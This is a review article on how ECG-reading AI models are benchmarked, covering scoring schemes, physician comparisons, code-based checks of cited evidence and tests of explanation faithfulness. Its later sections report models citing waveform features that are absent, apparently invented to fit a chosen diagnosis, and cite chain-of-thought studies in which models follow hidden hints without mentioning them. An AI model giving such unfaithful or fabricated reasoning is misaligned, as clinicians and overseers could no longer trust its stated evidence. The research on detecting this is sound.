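ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark covers 17 diagnoses: three degrees of AV block, four other conduction faults, two kinds of hypertrophy, two kinds of early beat, and heart attacks and ischaemia in three regions each. Oh and colleagues drew a decision diagram for each diagnosis from established criteria, and three internal medicine specialists checked the diagrams. The KAIST pipeline then measured the recordings. A recording entered the benchmark only if the pipeline's diagnosis matched the archive's label.

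The resulting dataset has 3,084 cases from PTB-XL and 3,359 from MIMIC-IV-ECG. The target was 100 patients with each condition and 100 without it, but PTB-XL had only three usable cases of second-degree AV block and nine of third-degree. The specialists reviewed 147 cases, one for each route through the diagrams in each archive, and checked the leads, time segments and values in the answer key. The developers reviewed the rest under the specialists' supervision and replaced any case that failed.

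The questioning follows CXReasonBench, an earlier benchmark that tests step-by-step diagnosis on chest X-rays. It opens with a yes-or-no question about the diagnosis. Whatever the model answers, it then goes through four steps for each finding in the diagram:

1. **Criterion:** choose which criterion to examine for this diagnosis.
2. **Finding:** state whether this recording shows the finding.
3. **Grounding:** choose the leads that show it, a time segment where it appears and the range that contains its measured value. Some findings need only one or two of these.
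4. **Decision:** answer yes, no or "further findings are required".

Most of the wrong options in the grounding step come from the same recording. If the question is where a QRS complex occurs, the options include a P wave, a T wave and a stretch outside the QRS complex. For a prolonged QRS duration, the options are 120–130, 130–140, 140–150, 150–160 and over 160 ms. All five meet the 120 ms criterion, so a model can't choose the correct range from the criterion alone. An LLM judge with no measured value in its reference text could not determine which range is correct.

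The models answer in their own words, and Gemini-3-Flash matches each reply to one of the options without grading the reply's quality.

### Scoring a partly correct chain

The strictest score, completion, is the share of cases in which the model gets every step right. A lenient version ignores wrong decisions when the correct answer was "further findings are required", but any other mistake still ends the case.

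Depth gives partial credit, from 0 to 4 points for each finding. The criterion, finding and decision steps are worth one point each, and the grounding questions split the remaining point equally. The model earns no more points for a finding after its first error. It then receives the correct answers for that finding and can earn all four points on the next one.

Oh and colleagues work through a hypothetical case of complete left bundle branch block with four findings.

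| Finding | First error | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Prolonged QRS duration | Picks the right segment but the wrong range of values | 1 + 1 + ½ = 2.5 |
| Dominant S waves in V1 and V2 | None | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4.0 |
| Upright QRS complex without Q waves in the lateral leads | Says that the finding is absent | 1 + 0 = 1.0 |
| Notched R waves in the lateral leads | Picks the wrong leads | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2.0 |

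The average is (2.5 + 4.0 + 1.0 + 2.0)/4 = 2.375. For completion, the whole case counts as a failure because the range in the first row is wrong.

The benchmark averages depth over findings, so this case counts four times as much as a case with one finding. The average also doesn't show where a model fails. A model with an average depth of 2 may fail at grounding on every finding, or it may score 4 on half the findings and 0 on the rest.

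### Right diagnoses, broken chains

The table gives results on PTB-XL for about half the models that Oh and colleagues tested, with a policy of random guessing for comparison.

| Model | Initial diagnosis (%) | Completion, strict (%) | Completion, lenient (%) | Depth (0–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG-R1, after reinforcement learning | 85.86 | 6.42 | 6.68 | 1.79 |
| GEM | 84.40 | 4.35 | 5.19 | 1.34 |
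| PULSE | 81.36 | 3.89 | 3.92 | 1.24 |
| OpenTSLM (3B) | 54.15 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| Hulu-Med (32B, medical) | 57.13 | 2.89 | 3.76 | 1.62 |
| MedGemma (27B, medical) | 55.22 | 1.23 | 2.59 | 1.52 |
| Qwen3-VL (32B, general) | 59.40 | 5.90 | 7.00 | 1.62 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 55.67 | 3.08 | 4.93 | 1.99 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 63.72 | 6.84 | 11.28 | 2.08 |
| GPT-5.2 | 67.67 | 6.26 | 8.33 | 1.99 |
| Random guessing | 49.65 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

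ECG-R1 gives the correct diagnosis in 86% of cases but completes the chain of evidence in only 6%. No model completes the chain in more than 7% of cases under the strict rule. On MIMIC-IV-ECG, the best score under this rule is also about 6%.

The initial scores of the general and medical models are weaker than they look, because in 1,707 of the 3,084 PTB-XL cases the patient does not have the condition in question. A model that always answered "no" would be right 55.4% of the time. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored only 0.3 points above that, and MedGemma scored slightly below it. Oh and colleagues attribute ECG-R1's high initial score to its training on recordings from both archives.

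The lenient rule helps Gemini-3-Flash most, so many of its chains broke because it gave a diagnosis before examining every finding. ECG-R1 gains almost nothing, so its chains mostly broke at other steps.

A low completion rate doesn't by itself show that a model reads ECGs badly, because the chains are long. The PTB-XL cases contain 34,145 questions, about 11 per case. If errors were independent, a reader who answered 97% of questions correctly would complete 72% of 11-question chains, and one who answered 78% correctly would complete 6.5%. To interpret the models' scores, we need to know how well people do on the same questions and which questions the models get wrong.

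### Two physicians take the same test

A general practitioner and an internal medicine specialist answered the questions for 147 cases, again one for each route through the diagrams. They saw the plotted ECGs but not the pipeline's output.

On the 73 PTB-XL cases, the general practitioner and the specialist each got 63 initial diagnoses right and ECG-R1 got 62, so a yes-or-no question about the diagnosis would have shown almost no difference between them. But the general practitioner completed 41 chains (56%) and the specialist 52 (71%), while ECG-R1 completed only six (8%). On the 74 MIMIC-IV-ECG cases, the general practitioner completed 51% and the specialist 76%, and none of the three models tested completed more than 7%.

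The next table breaks the PTB-XL results down by type of question. All figures are percentages.

| Question | GEM | ECG-R1 | Gemini-3-Flash | General practitioner | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | 60.4 | 85.2 | 96.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Finding | 63.7 | 73.1 | 61.0 | 89.6 | 93.4 |
| Leads | 48.8 | 53.7 | 68.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| Time segment | 27.5 | 25.7 | 53.3 | 100.0 | 99.4 |
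| Measured value | 26.2 | 29.9 | 36.4 | 95.3 | 100.0 |
| Decision | 33.0 | 35.7 | 67.0 | 86.8 | 92.3 |

Gemini-3-Flash nearly always picks the right criterion to examine, but it identifies the finding only 61% of the time, when guessing would score 50%. GEM and ECG-R1 score close to chance when they have to locate or measure anything. Chance is 25% for choosing among four segments and 20% for choosing among five ranges.

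The input may be part of the problem. GEM and ECG-R1 can take a signal as well as an image, but Oh and colleagues report giving every model except OpenTSLM a plotted image. At the input size of GEM's image encoder, one pixel can cover 30 ms, so adjacent 10 ms ranges may look identical. The question format may also have contributed. Oh and colleagues read the replies and found that models fine-tuned on ECGs were sensitive to changes in the instructions, which could explain some of the errors at the decision step.

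The physicians' measurements are surprisingly good, given that most of the QRS ranges are only 10 ms wide and the two cardiologists in Fan and colleagues' comparison differed by 12 ms in their median QRS durations. Unbiased software with CED-Net's error spread of 5.4 ms would choose the correct 10 ms range only about 58% of the time. The physicians may have measured on enlarged digital images, or the ranges for other features may be much wider than those for QRS duration. Oh and colleagues don't explain how the physicians measured, so the physicians' scores of 95% to 100% are not yet a reliable human standard for measuring intervals.

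The multiple-choice format could also have confused a model that was able to measure, so Oh and colleagues repeated the test without answer options for the segment and the value. The model wrote a time interval or a number, and its answers were scored by a fixed rule. A time interval passed if its overlap with a correct one was at least half of the total time the two covered. For a 124 ms QRS complex, an interval of the right length could start 40 ms too early and still pass, so this tests whether a model can find the wave rather than its exact edges.

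Strict completion fell from 6.42% to 5.84% for ECG-R1, from 6.84% to 6.32% for Gemini-3-Flash, and from 4.35% to 4.22% for GEM, so the multiple-choice format did not cause the low scores.

### Turning claims into code

ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark tests what a model can answer when prompted, but doesn't grade explanations the model writes unprompted. Xu and colleagues built ECG_ReasonEval to do that. Its Perception part checks whether the recording contains the features the explanation describes, and its Deduction part checks whether those features fit the diagnosis.

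For Perception, a Claude Opus 4.5 agent reads the explanation, lists each specific finding and writes Python code to test it. The code can use the raw signal and a table of measurements from a neural network that marks the waves. To test a claim that the heart rate is over 100, the code looks up the average rate and returns true or false. The agent skips diagnoses, vague remarks and anything about pacemakers. If the code crashes, the agent receives the error message and tries again.

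Xu and colleagues also tried dividing the work among several agents, which lowered the share of true findings the system could verify from 83% to 72%. When the agent wrote code without listing the findings first, the share was 63%.

This method can detect the false PR interval that the LLM judge missed, 260 ms in a patient whose true value is 220 ms, because the code has access to the measured value. Whether it does depends on the test the agent writes. Checking that the PR interval is within 20 ms of 260 ms would reject the claim, while checking only that it exceeds 200 ms would accept it. The published prompts specify a literal translation of each claim but no tolerance for numbers.

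### Checking the checker

Xu and colleagues tuned Perception on 100 MIMIC-IV-ECG recordings with cardiologists' notes and tested it on 900 others. If the notes are right, a perfect checker would verify every finding in them. Perception verified 83.0%. It verified at least half the findings in 93.9% of notes and all of them in 66.9%.

They then reversed the notes' wording, changing "wide" to "narrow", "ST elevation" to "ST depression" and "left" to "right". The checker still accepted every finding in 12.4% of these notes. The rate for individual findings, which the paper doesn't give, could be much higher. For example, if a note had two reversed findings and the checker independently accepted each 35% of the time, it would accept both about 12% of the time. The test contained no wrong numbers, so it doesn't show how often the checker would accept a PR interval of 260 ms in place of 220 ms.

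A low acceptance rate for reversed notes is reassuring only if the checker also accepts true ones. When Xu and colleagues replaced Claude Opus 4.5 with the older, weaker Claude 3 Haiku, the system accepted only 2.7% of reversed notes, but it fully verified only 24.4% of the original notes.

Physicians on the team examined the failures among the 100 tuning notes and traced 63% of them to the program that marks the waves. In another 17%, the physicians all agreed that the code was right and the cardiologist's note was wrong. One of those notes reports a short PR interval that the reviewers considered normal. The remaining causes included borderline values, such as a QRS duration of 121 ms against a limit of 120 ms, and phrases such as "within normal limits", which the code couldn't check without the patient's age.

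Xu and colleagues find the 63% encouraging, because a better wave-marking program can replace the current one without changes to the rest of the system. Their own comparison supports this, since the checker verified 83.0% of findings with the neural network and 75.4% with older rule-based programs. Until the marking improves, though, a true statement can fail because the software misplaced the end of a wave, and the score doesn't distinguish this from a false statement.

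### Why long explanations fail

Perception's strictest score counts an explanation as correct only if every finding passes. If the checker verifies each true finding with probability $p$, and its errors are independent, all $n$ findings in an accurate explanation pass with probability

$$P(\text{all pass})=p^{\,n}.$$

With $p=0.83$, the results are:

| Findings cited | Chance that all pass |
|---|---|
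| 1 | 83% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 3 | 57% |
| 5 | 39% |
| 10 | 16% |

An explanation with five findings, each as reliable as a finding in a cardiologist's note, would therefore fail 61% of the time, so a model could raise its score by including fewer findings.

This effect may have changed the ranking of the models. On questions about wave shape, ECG_ReasonEval fully verified 30% of OpenTSLM's explanations and 16% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. But it verified 60% of OpenTSLM's individual findings and 64% of Gemini's. The most likely reason is that OpenTSLM cited fewer findings per explanation, although its errors might also have been concentrated in fewer explanations.

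The share of individual findings that are verified has the opposite weakness. A model can raise it by adding safe statements, such as "the QRS complex is narrow", which is true of most patients. A fairer score would count only the findings that matter to the diagnosis and deduct points for any that are missing.

### Matching the argument to a diagnosis

For Deduction, Xu and colleagues collected diagnostic criteria from LITFL's ECG library, Wikipedia, ECGPedia and the emergency medicine reference WikiEM. Language models cleaned up the articles and stored the criteria under each diagnosis. To score an explanation, the system deletes the diagnosis name and finds the stored entries closest to the remaining text. The main score, precision at 5, is the share of the five closest entries that belong to the patient's true diagnosis.

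Three physicians independently wrote the criteria used to test this. For incomplete right bundle branch block, one physician gave a detailed definition, and four of the five closest entries were for the correct condition, for a score of 0.8. Another wrote only that the QRS lasts 0.10 to 0.11 seconds and resembles right bundle branch block without meeting the criteria for the complete form. The two closest entries were for the left bundle, but the next three were correct, for a score of 0.6. Across all conditions, the physicians' average scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.78.

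Deduction is only a rough test of sufficiency, because it compares the meaning of texts and doesn't apply thresholds. An explanation that cites "a prolonged PR interval of 190 ms" would probably retrieve much the same entries as one that cites 220 ms, even though 190 ms doesn't meet the criterion.

The score also depends on the patient's true diagnosis, not the model's. If a model wrongly diagnoses right bundle branch block and cites evidence that would justify it, the argument is sound, but it retrieves entries for the wrong condition and scores close to zero. Deduction therefore combines the quality of the argument with the correctness of the diagnosis.

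### How the models scored

Xu and colleagues tested OpenTSLM, QoQ-Med (a medical model that also reads scans and health records), Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude received the ECG either as numbers or as a plot, and Gemini received only the plot. There were four tasks. One was to name the diagnosis on MIMIC-IV-ECG, and the other three were to name the diagnosis, the rhythm and any abnormal wave shapes on ECG-QA. The table gives the lowest and highest scores across the tasks.

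| Source of the text | Findings verified | Explanations fully verified | Deduction, precision at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, plot | 63–67% | 15–16% | 0.27–0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, plot | 52–59% | 3–6% | 0.20–0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, numbers | 53–66% | 2–9% | 0.09–0.22 |
| OpenTSLM | 52–62% | 7–30% | 0.07–0.21 |
| QoQ-Med | 46–69% | 0–25% | 0.08–0.19 |
| Physicians, from the validation tests | 83% | 67% | 0.75–0.78 |

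Xu and colleagues conclude that signal-trained models perceive features well but lack medical knowledge, and that general-purpose models have the knowledge but invent features. The Deduction scores support the claim about knowledge, but the claim about perception relies on a few high scores for full verification. Gemini had a larger share of its findings verified than either signal-trained model on three of the four tasks.

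The gap between Gemini's 16% and the physicians' 67% is also partly due to the number of findings in each explanation. Gemini's scores are about what we would expect if each explanation had four findings, while the cardiologists' notes probably averaged about two. With four findings, a cardiologist's note would pass in full 47% of the time, still about three times Gemini's rate.

It's also hard to say how good 60% is for individual findings. Many patients have a regular rhythm and a narrow QRS complex, so a standard description would often pass even if it wasn't based on the ECG. Scoring each explanation against another patient's recording would show how many findings pass this way, but Xu and colleagues don't report doing this.

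In one example from Xu and colleagues, Claude correctly diagnoses a heart attack but cites deep QS complexes (QRS complexes that consist of a single downward wave), which would support the diagnosis but aren't in the recording. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that Claude chose the diagnosis first and then made up the evidence. They may be right, but a model that misread the waveform and based its diagnosis on the misreading would write the same text. OpenTSLM has the reverse problem in another example, where it correctly reports inverted T waves but misses the left ventricular hypertrophy that they help to indicate.

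### What each method can detect

The two methods detect different faults, as a few examples show.

| Fault | ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark | ECG_ReasonEval |
|---|---|---|
| QRS duration of 150 ms given as 125 ms | Detected, because the values fall in different ranges | Detected only if the code tests the number as well as the limit |
| Notched R waves left out of the case for left bundle branch block | Can't occur, because the questions cover every finding | Passes Perception, but may lower Deduction |
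| An extra finding that the recording doesn't contain | Can't occur, because the model only answers set questions | Usually detected by Perception |
| A true value that doesn't meet the criterion | Partly tested, by asking whether the finding is present | Passes Perception and may pass Deduction |
| True evidence that the model did not use | Not detected | Not detected |

A hospital auditing explanations its doctors have already received would need something like ECG_ReasonEval. A developer testing whether a model can measure a QRS complex would learn more from the fixed questions, because the model can't avoid the difficult ones.

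Neither score establishes faithfulness. Oh and colleagues ran separate experiments for that, in which they removed the ECG or swapped it for another patient's.

Besides borderline values, their benchmark excludes noisy recordings and patients with several overlapping conditions, and they describe it as a test of minimum competence. Its 17 diagnoses don't include atrial fibrillation or a long QT interval. A model with a high score could still fail on many of the patients for whom a clinician would most want a second opinion.

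Another objection is that the benchmark requires a model to examine every criterion, while an experienced clinician may stop once one finding settles the diagnosis. Oh and colleagues accept this objection and plan to weight findings by how certain and how serious they are. The human results suggest that the requirement lowered the specialist's scores. In both archives, the specialist did worst on the decision step, which includes judging whether the evidence was complete. Some of the specialist's failed chains are therefore weak evidence about the ability to read an ECG.

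Both methods also depend on software to mark the waves. Oh and colleagues scored their pipeline's marks with a 150 ms tolerance, which is too wide to confirm that a duration is right to within 10 ms. Their filter removes a recording if a measurement error changes the diagnosis. But measuring a 134 ms QRS complex as 124 ms doesn't change the diagnosis, so the recording stays in and the answer key gives the wrong range unless a reviewer notices.

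### Later tests and newer models

Several later projects compare cited values with measurements. *Diagnosing as Cardiologists Do* tests whether the heart rate, PR interval and QRS duration in its model's reports match the measured ones. *Holtercare-Bench* (2026) asks models to choose the exact times of abnormal beats in long-term recordings, in milliseconds, from very similar options. *Cardiologent* (2026) uses an LLM judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to rate whether cited features are real and whether their values match the signal. The paper calls this faithfulness, though the judge is rating the accuracy of the evidence.

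The newest models in the two March benchmarks are GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Flash, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer models exist, but no scores for them on either benchmark appear to have been published by October 2026. In *CardioBench* (2026), a broader test of language models in cardiology, ECG interpretation was the weakest task. The best model scored 20.15, compared with 35 to 52 for other kinds of heart image. The score doesn't show whether the models failed at measuring, applying criteria or both.

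*RAG-TRACE* (Irankhah, Salehzehi and Hosseini, 2026) replaces the agent's code with fixed rules. GPT-4.1-mini wrote reports on 1,083 PTB-XL patients using retrieved criteria, and the rules then used 12SL's measurements to check each criterion that a report applied. In 46.8% of reports, at least one criterion failed the check or couldn't be tested. Of the 647 criteria the rules withdrew, 639 had no numerical test and only eight were contradicted by the measurements. A checker that reported both kinds as "unsupported" would make the model seem to misstate measurements far more often than it did.

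Fixed rules also make measuring programs easy to compare. For a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, 12SL's measurements contradicted 211 criteria, and Uni-G's contradicted 203 of those, so the choice between these two programs made little difference to which claims failed.

Passing the check was weaker evidence. Irankhah and colleagues compared the criteria that passed with the cardiologists' statements about each patient. Of the 204 passing criteria that GPT-4.1-mini applied, only 27.5% had a matching statement. Each rule tests one simple threshold, such as a heart rate of at least 100, and a patient can cross it without having the condition the cardiologist would report.

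## Testing whether the cited evidence produced the diagnosis

Software can confirm that a cited PR interval of 220 ms is accurate, but this doesn't show that the model used it to reach the diagnosis. Testing that requires changing the evidence and seeing whether the diagnosis changes.

### A causal definition

An explanation is faithful if changing the cited feature changes the diagnosis, and changing unrelated features doesn't. For first-degree AV block, let $d$ be the diagnosis, and let $x_{160}$ and $x_{240}$ be two versions of one recording that differ only in the PR interval, at 160 and 240 ms. The effect of the PR interval on the model is

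$$\Delta_{\text{PR}}=P(d\mid x_{240})-P(d\mid x_{160}).$$

The result is close to 1 if the model relies on the PR interval. For an unrelated feature, such as a slightly lower T wave, the same calculation should give a result close to 0.

The edit has to cross the diagnostic threshold, because lengthening a PR interval from 220 to 230 ms shouldn't change the diagnosis. Which features are unrelated also depends on the diagnosis. Deleting one QRS complex leaves the other PR intervals unchanged, but it should change the diagnosis from first-degree to second-degree block.

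Redundant evidence complicates the test. Suppose a model diagnoses left bundle branch block from notched R waves in leads I, V5 and V6. If the experimenter smooths out the notch in V6 alone, the model may rightly keep its diagnosis because the other two leads still show notches. Testing one lead at a time would make all three look irrelevant, so the experimenter should also remove all the cited evidence at once.

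Accurate evidence can fail the causal test because a model may reach the diagnosis without using the measurement it cites. It might recognise first-degree block from the general look of the trace and separately estimate the PR interval when it writes its reasons. Or it might choose the diagnosis first and then write a number that usually goes with it. If the model writes 220 ms and the patient's PR interval happens to be 220 ms, the number is correct in both cases, although it played no part in the diagnosis. A rule-based program avoids this problem because it derives the diagnosis from the measurement.

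For a model that writes its reasons before its answer, there are two links to test, one from the recording to the stated evidence and one from the stated evidence to the diagnosis.

### Withholding or swapping the ECG

Oh and colleagues tested how much the answers depend on the recording. They asked three models the ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark questions again, first with no ECG and then with an ECG from a patient with a different diagnosis. The table gives the results on PTB-XL.

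| Model and score | Correct ECG | No ECG | Another patient's ECG |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEM, initial diagnosis (%) | 84.40 | 55.35 | 54.90 |
| ECG-R1, initial diagnosis (%) | 85.86 | 50.06 | 54.15 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, initial diagnosis (%) | 63.72 | 55.12 | 55.54 |
| GEM, depth (0–4) | 1.34 | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| ECG-R1, depth (0–4) | 1.79 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, depth (0–4) | 2.08 | 1.88 | 1.85 |

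The initial diagnoses clearly depend on the ECG. Without it, GEM's accuracy matches, to two decimal places, what a model would score by answering "no" to every question. It also matches on MIMIC-IV-ECG, at 50.73%, so GEM almost certainly answered "no" every time. With another patient's ECG, a model should score low. If it read that ECG perfectly, it would score about 55%, because that patient usually doesn't have the condition in question and the model would usually answer "no".

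Depth, the average progress through the four steps for each finding, keeps most of its value (72% to 91%) across both archives. Oh and colleagues conclude that the models use the ECG for an overall impression and get little from it when they have to locate or measure a feature.

The percentages make the evidence look stronger than it is, because a model can earn much of the depth score without an ECG. The first point is for choosing the right criterion, which requires only textbook knowledge, and guessing the finding earns the second point half the time. A model that knew every criterion and guessed every finding would therefore average at least 1.5.

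A fairer measure is the number of points the recording adds, which is 0.28 for ECG-R1, 0.31 for GEM and 0.20 for Gemini-3-Flash. Each gain is about a tenth of the points the model was missing without an ECG. The specialist who answered part of the same test averaged 3.73. Even by this fairer measure, the recording contributes little to the models' answers about evidence.

Gemini-3-Flash's results are similar when measured by completion, the share of cases with every step right. Its completion was 6.84% with the correct ECG and 5.35% with another patient's. ECG-R1's completion fell from 6.42% with the correct ECG to 3.44% with another patient's and 0.39% with none. Neither a wrong ECG nor a missing one gives the model any information about the patient, so the missing image probably disrupted ECG-R1 in other ways. Swapping the ECG is therefore a cleaner test than withholding it.

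For GEM and ECG-R1, the diagnosis depends heavily on the recording, while the answers about evidence barely do. We would expect this if the models produced the diagnosis and the evidence separately. But the models gave this evidence in reply to later questions, not in an explanation of their first answer. A model could also use the PR interval internally and still be unable to choose the right range of values. Swapping the whole recording changes every feature at once, so it can't show which one the diagnosis depended on.

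A model may not need the ECG if other information predicts the answer. *ECG Mirage* (2026) gave four vision-language models, without task-specific training, ECGs and health-record text from emergency department patients and tested them on two tasks that involved predicting clinical outcomes. The models did not do consistently better with the right patient's ECG than with another patient's ECG or the text alone. An ECG may contain little information about those outcomes, so the result doesn't apply directly to AV block, but it shows that a model's score may not show whether the model used the ECG.

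The same study then trained small additions to a frozen model to make it depend more on the matching ECG. This widened the gap between matched and mismatched recordings on both tasks, but low-rank adaptation, a more common training method, still predicted outcomes more accurately than these additions.

### Supplying the correct evidence

The second link is from the stated evidence to the diagnosis. Oh and colleagues tested it by giving each model the correct answers to all the earlier questions, including every finding, its location and its value, and then asking for the final diagnosis. The table shows percent accuracy on PTB-XL. They tested only three models on the versions without the correct ECG.

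| Model | Initial diagnosis | Evidence and correct ECG | Evidence, no ECG | Evidence and another patient's ECG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hulu-Med (32B) | 57.13 | 99.29 | – | – |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 63.72 | 91.96 | 93.29 | 91.60 |
| GEM | 84.40 | 67.28 | 30.51 | 31.26 |
| PULSE | 81.36 | 34.50 | – | – |
| ECG-R1 | 85.86 | 22.60 | 15.82 | 17.06 |
| Random guessing | 49.65 | 33.70 | – | – |

Hulu-Med improves from little better than guessing to almost perfect, so its diagnosis must depend on the supplied evidence. Gemini-3-Flash does as well with no ECG as with the correct one. Both models can apply criteria to someone else's findings, but this doesn't show that they do so when they diagnose unaided. Their low initial scores suggest that they rarely have usable findings of their own.

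ECG-R1 falls from 86% to 23%, below random guessing. The answer format, rather than a failure to use evidence, may explain the drop. The initial question allowed only "yes" or "no", while the final one added a third option, "further findings are required". This option was always wrong because the model already had every finding, but ECG-R1 often chose it. Oh and colleagues suggest that narrow fine-tuning left the ECG models unable to interpret an unfamiliar option.

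The third option also seems to have confused at least one physician. On a subset of 73 cases, the general practitioner got 86.3% of the initial diagnoses right, but only 72.6% of the final ones, with all the evidence supplied. The specialist went from 86.3% to 89.0%. Gemini-3-Flash reached 94.5% on the same cases.

To remove the confound, Oh and colleagues repeated the test with only "yes" and "no" allowed. They supplied the findings one at a time and asked for a diagnosis after each. ECG-R1 was right about 90% of the time once it had all or nearly all of the findings. Even then, it returned "further findings are required" in 5.6% of PTB-XL cases and 8.5% of MIMIC-IV-ECG cases, although this was no longer an option.

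The yes-or-no result shows that ECG-R1's collapse came largely from the answer format, but it can't establish that ECG-R1 used the evidence. A model that ignored the findings and repeated its first answer would have scored 86%, close to ECG-R1's 90%. A better test would pair the supplied evidence with another patient's ECG and allow only "yes" or "no". The published tests with swapped ECGs kept the third option.

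GEM's results with the third option still suggest that its final decision depended on more than the written findings. With the same correct evidence in the prompt, its accuracy fell from 67% to 31% when the ECG was missing or belonged to someone else. "Further findings are required" may be a sensible answer when the ECG and the text disagree, but that doesn't explain the similar fall when the ECG was missing.

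### Did the model make up its reasons afterwards?

Xu and colleagues argue that some models choose a diagnosis first and then invent the justification. Part of their evidence is that, across models and tasks, final accuracy correlated at 0.70 with Deduction, a measure of how well the text matches criteria for the true diagnosis, but at only 0.18 with Perception, a measure of whether the cited features are in the recording. They conclude that a model can score well without reading the signal correctly, and suggest that successful models may have memorised which texts go with which diagnoses.

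Part of the first correlation comes from the scoring, because a wrong diagnosis lowers both accuracy and Deduction, however well the model supports it. Xu and colleagues also report that when the diagnosis is wrong, Deduction is almost always wrong. The scoring would produce this pattern even if the model reasoned carefully from misread features.

The second correlation depends heavily on one model. The full results contain 20 combinations of model, input format and task. Recalculating the correlations from these results gives 0.70 and 0.18 only if the four for Gemini 3.1 Pro are left out. Including Gemini raises the correlation with Deduction to about 0.88 and the correlation with Perception, measured as the share of findings verified, to about 0.50. Gemini was the most accurate model on every task and came first or second for findings verified, so including it weakens the claim that accuracy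 has little to do with perception. The 20 results come from only four models, so neither version of the correlation is precise.

Even a precisely estimated correlation between how well models describe signals and how well they diagnose wouldn't measure faithfulness, because a model could do both well without basing its diagnosis on the features it describes. A weak correlation is also compatible with faithful explanations, for instance if models often misread features and based their diagnoses on the misreadings.

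The argument also relies on a case in which Claude Opus 4.5 correctly diagnosed a heart attack but cited deep Q waves and QS complexes that the recording doesn't contain. Xu and colleagues point out that the model's text states the diagnosis before the reasons. A language model writes from left to right, so the written reasons can't have influenced the diagnosis. However, the model processed the image before it wrote anything, so a misreading of the trace could still have preceded the diagnosis.

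Claude may cite Q waves that aren't there because it misread the trace or because it invented them to fit a diagnosis of heart attack. Asking about Q waves in the same trace in a new conversation that doesn't mention heart attacks can help separate these explanations. If Claude still reports them, it probably misread the trace. If it reports none, it more likely invented them to fit the diagnosis. Repeating this for many patients would also show how often Claude reports nonexistent Q waves in people it considers healthy.

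### Lessons from research on reasoning traces

Researchers have studied the same problem outside medicine in reasoning traces, the text a language model writes on the way to its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) arranged the examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always "(A)". This and similar cues lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36% on a set of 13 reasoning tasks. The models' explanations supported the wrong answers but almost never mentioned the cue.

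*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) left the question unchanged and altered the model's reasoning trace, either by cutting it short or by inserting mistakes, to see whether the final answer changed. The answer changed often on some tasks and rarely on others. Larger models tended to depend less on their written reasoning.

Two years later, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

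*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested models without hints, using pairs of questions such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Some models answered "yes" to both and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate of such contradictions ranged from 13% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking.

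Developers have replaced all these models, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the methods would be easy to apply to ECGs. A researcher could print "first-degree AV block" in the corner of an image from a patient whose PR interval is 160 ms. If the model then diagnoses the block and cites a PR interval of 220 ms without mentioning the printed words, the explanation is unfaithful. This test doesn't require editing the waveform. The researcher could also ask whether the PR interval is longer than 200 ms and, separately, whether it is 200 ms or shorter.

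Lanham and colleagues' method tests only whether the answer depends on the written reasoning. A model could invent a PR interval in the first line of its reasoning and then base its diagnosis on that reasoning. It could also ignore its written reasoning but still depend on the PR interval in the recording. Citing the interval would then be faithful in the causal sense, even though the written reasoning did not affect the diagnosis.

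Training can widen the gap between the evidence a model cites and the evidence it uses. For example, Jin and colleagues trained ECG-R1 with a phrase-matching reward that gives no extra credit when the diagnosis depended on the cited interval.

### Existing tests that edit the waveform

Several groups have edited ECGs to see what changes a model's output, mostly with classifiers that return a probability and no explanation. *ExECG* (2026) generates a counterfactual, an altered version of the recording that moves the classifier towards another diagnosis. In one example, the edit raised the probability of atrial fibrillation from 0.0005 to 0.7712. It also introduced irregular wave shapes that are not a feature of atrial fibrillation, so the increase may not come from changes a cardiologist would consider relevant.

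A counterfactual generator searches for any edit that changes the diagnosis, whereas a faithfulness test alters the feature cited in the explanation and checks whether the diagnosis changes. If a generator changes the diagnosis by lengthening the PR interval and flattening the T wave, we learn that the two edits together were enough, but not whether the PR interval mattered.

*UniCoMTE* (2025) also generates counterfactual ECGs for classifiers. It presents 47 correctly classified abnormal recordings, each with a version altered to move the prediction towards "normal" drawn in red beneath the original. The paper includes a questionnaire for a clinical expert to rate how well each plot clarifies the model's reasoning. Such ratings show whether the explanation makes sense to an expert, who may find a change convincing because it matches the textbook, even if the classifier relied on something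 else.

*CARE-ECG* (2026) answers questions such as whether a shorter QT interval would lower the risk of a heart attack by changing variables that represent the evidence in a Bayesian network (a graph of probabilities), without editing the waveform. It looks for the smallest change that alters the most likely diagnosis, usually a change to one variable, for example from "high" to "mid". The answer describes how the network uses that variable, but not whether the variable would change if someone shortened the QT interval in the signal.

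Wang and colleagues made the closest published edits, which they used for training questions. The average error of their PR-interval edits was well under the limit of 25 ms. Two physicians reviewed 40 of these edits and, on a scale from 0 to 1, gave average ratings of 0.80 for reaching the target and 0.78 for preserving other features. Those scores may be good enough for training data, but in a causal test, an edit that also disturbs the QRS complex could lead to the wrong conclusion.

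*Feedback-Robust AI for Patient Knowledge Graphs* (2026) uses better controls. It edits the heart rate in ECGs and other monitoring signals by stretching or compressing time. Each test includes a sham edit, which runs the same procedure with a stretch factor of 1, so any change it causes in the output must come from the processing. It also compares the trained model with a version whose final weights are random, and with a simple rule applied to the edited signal.

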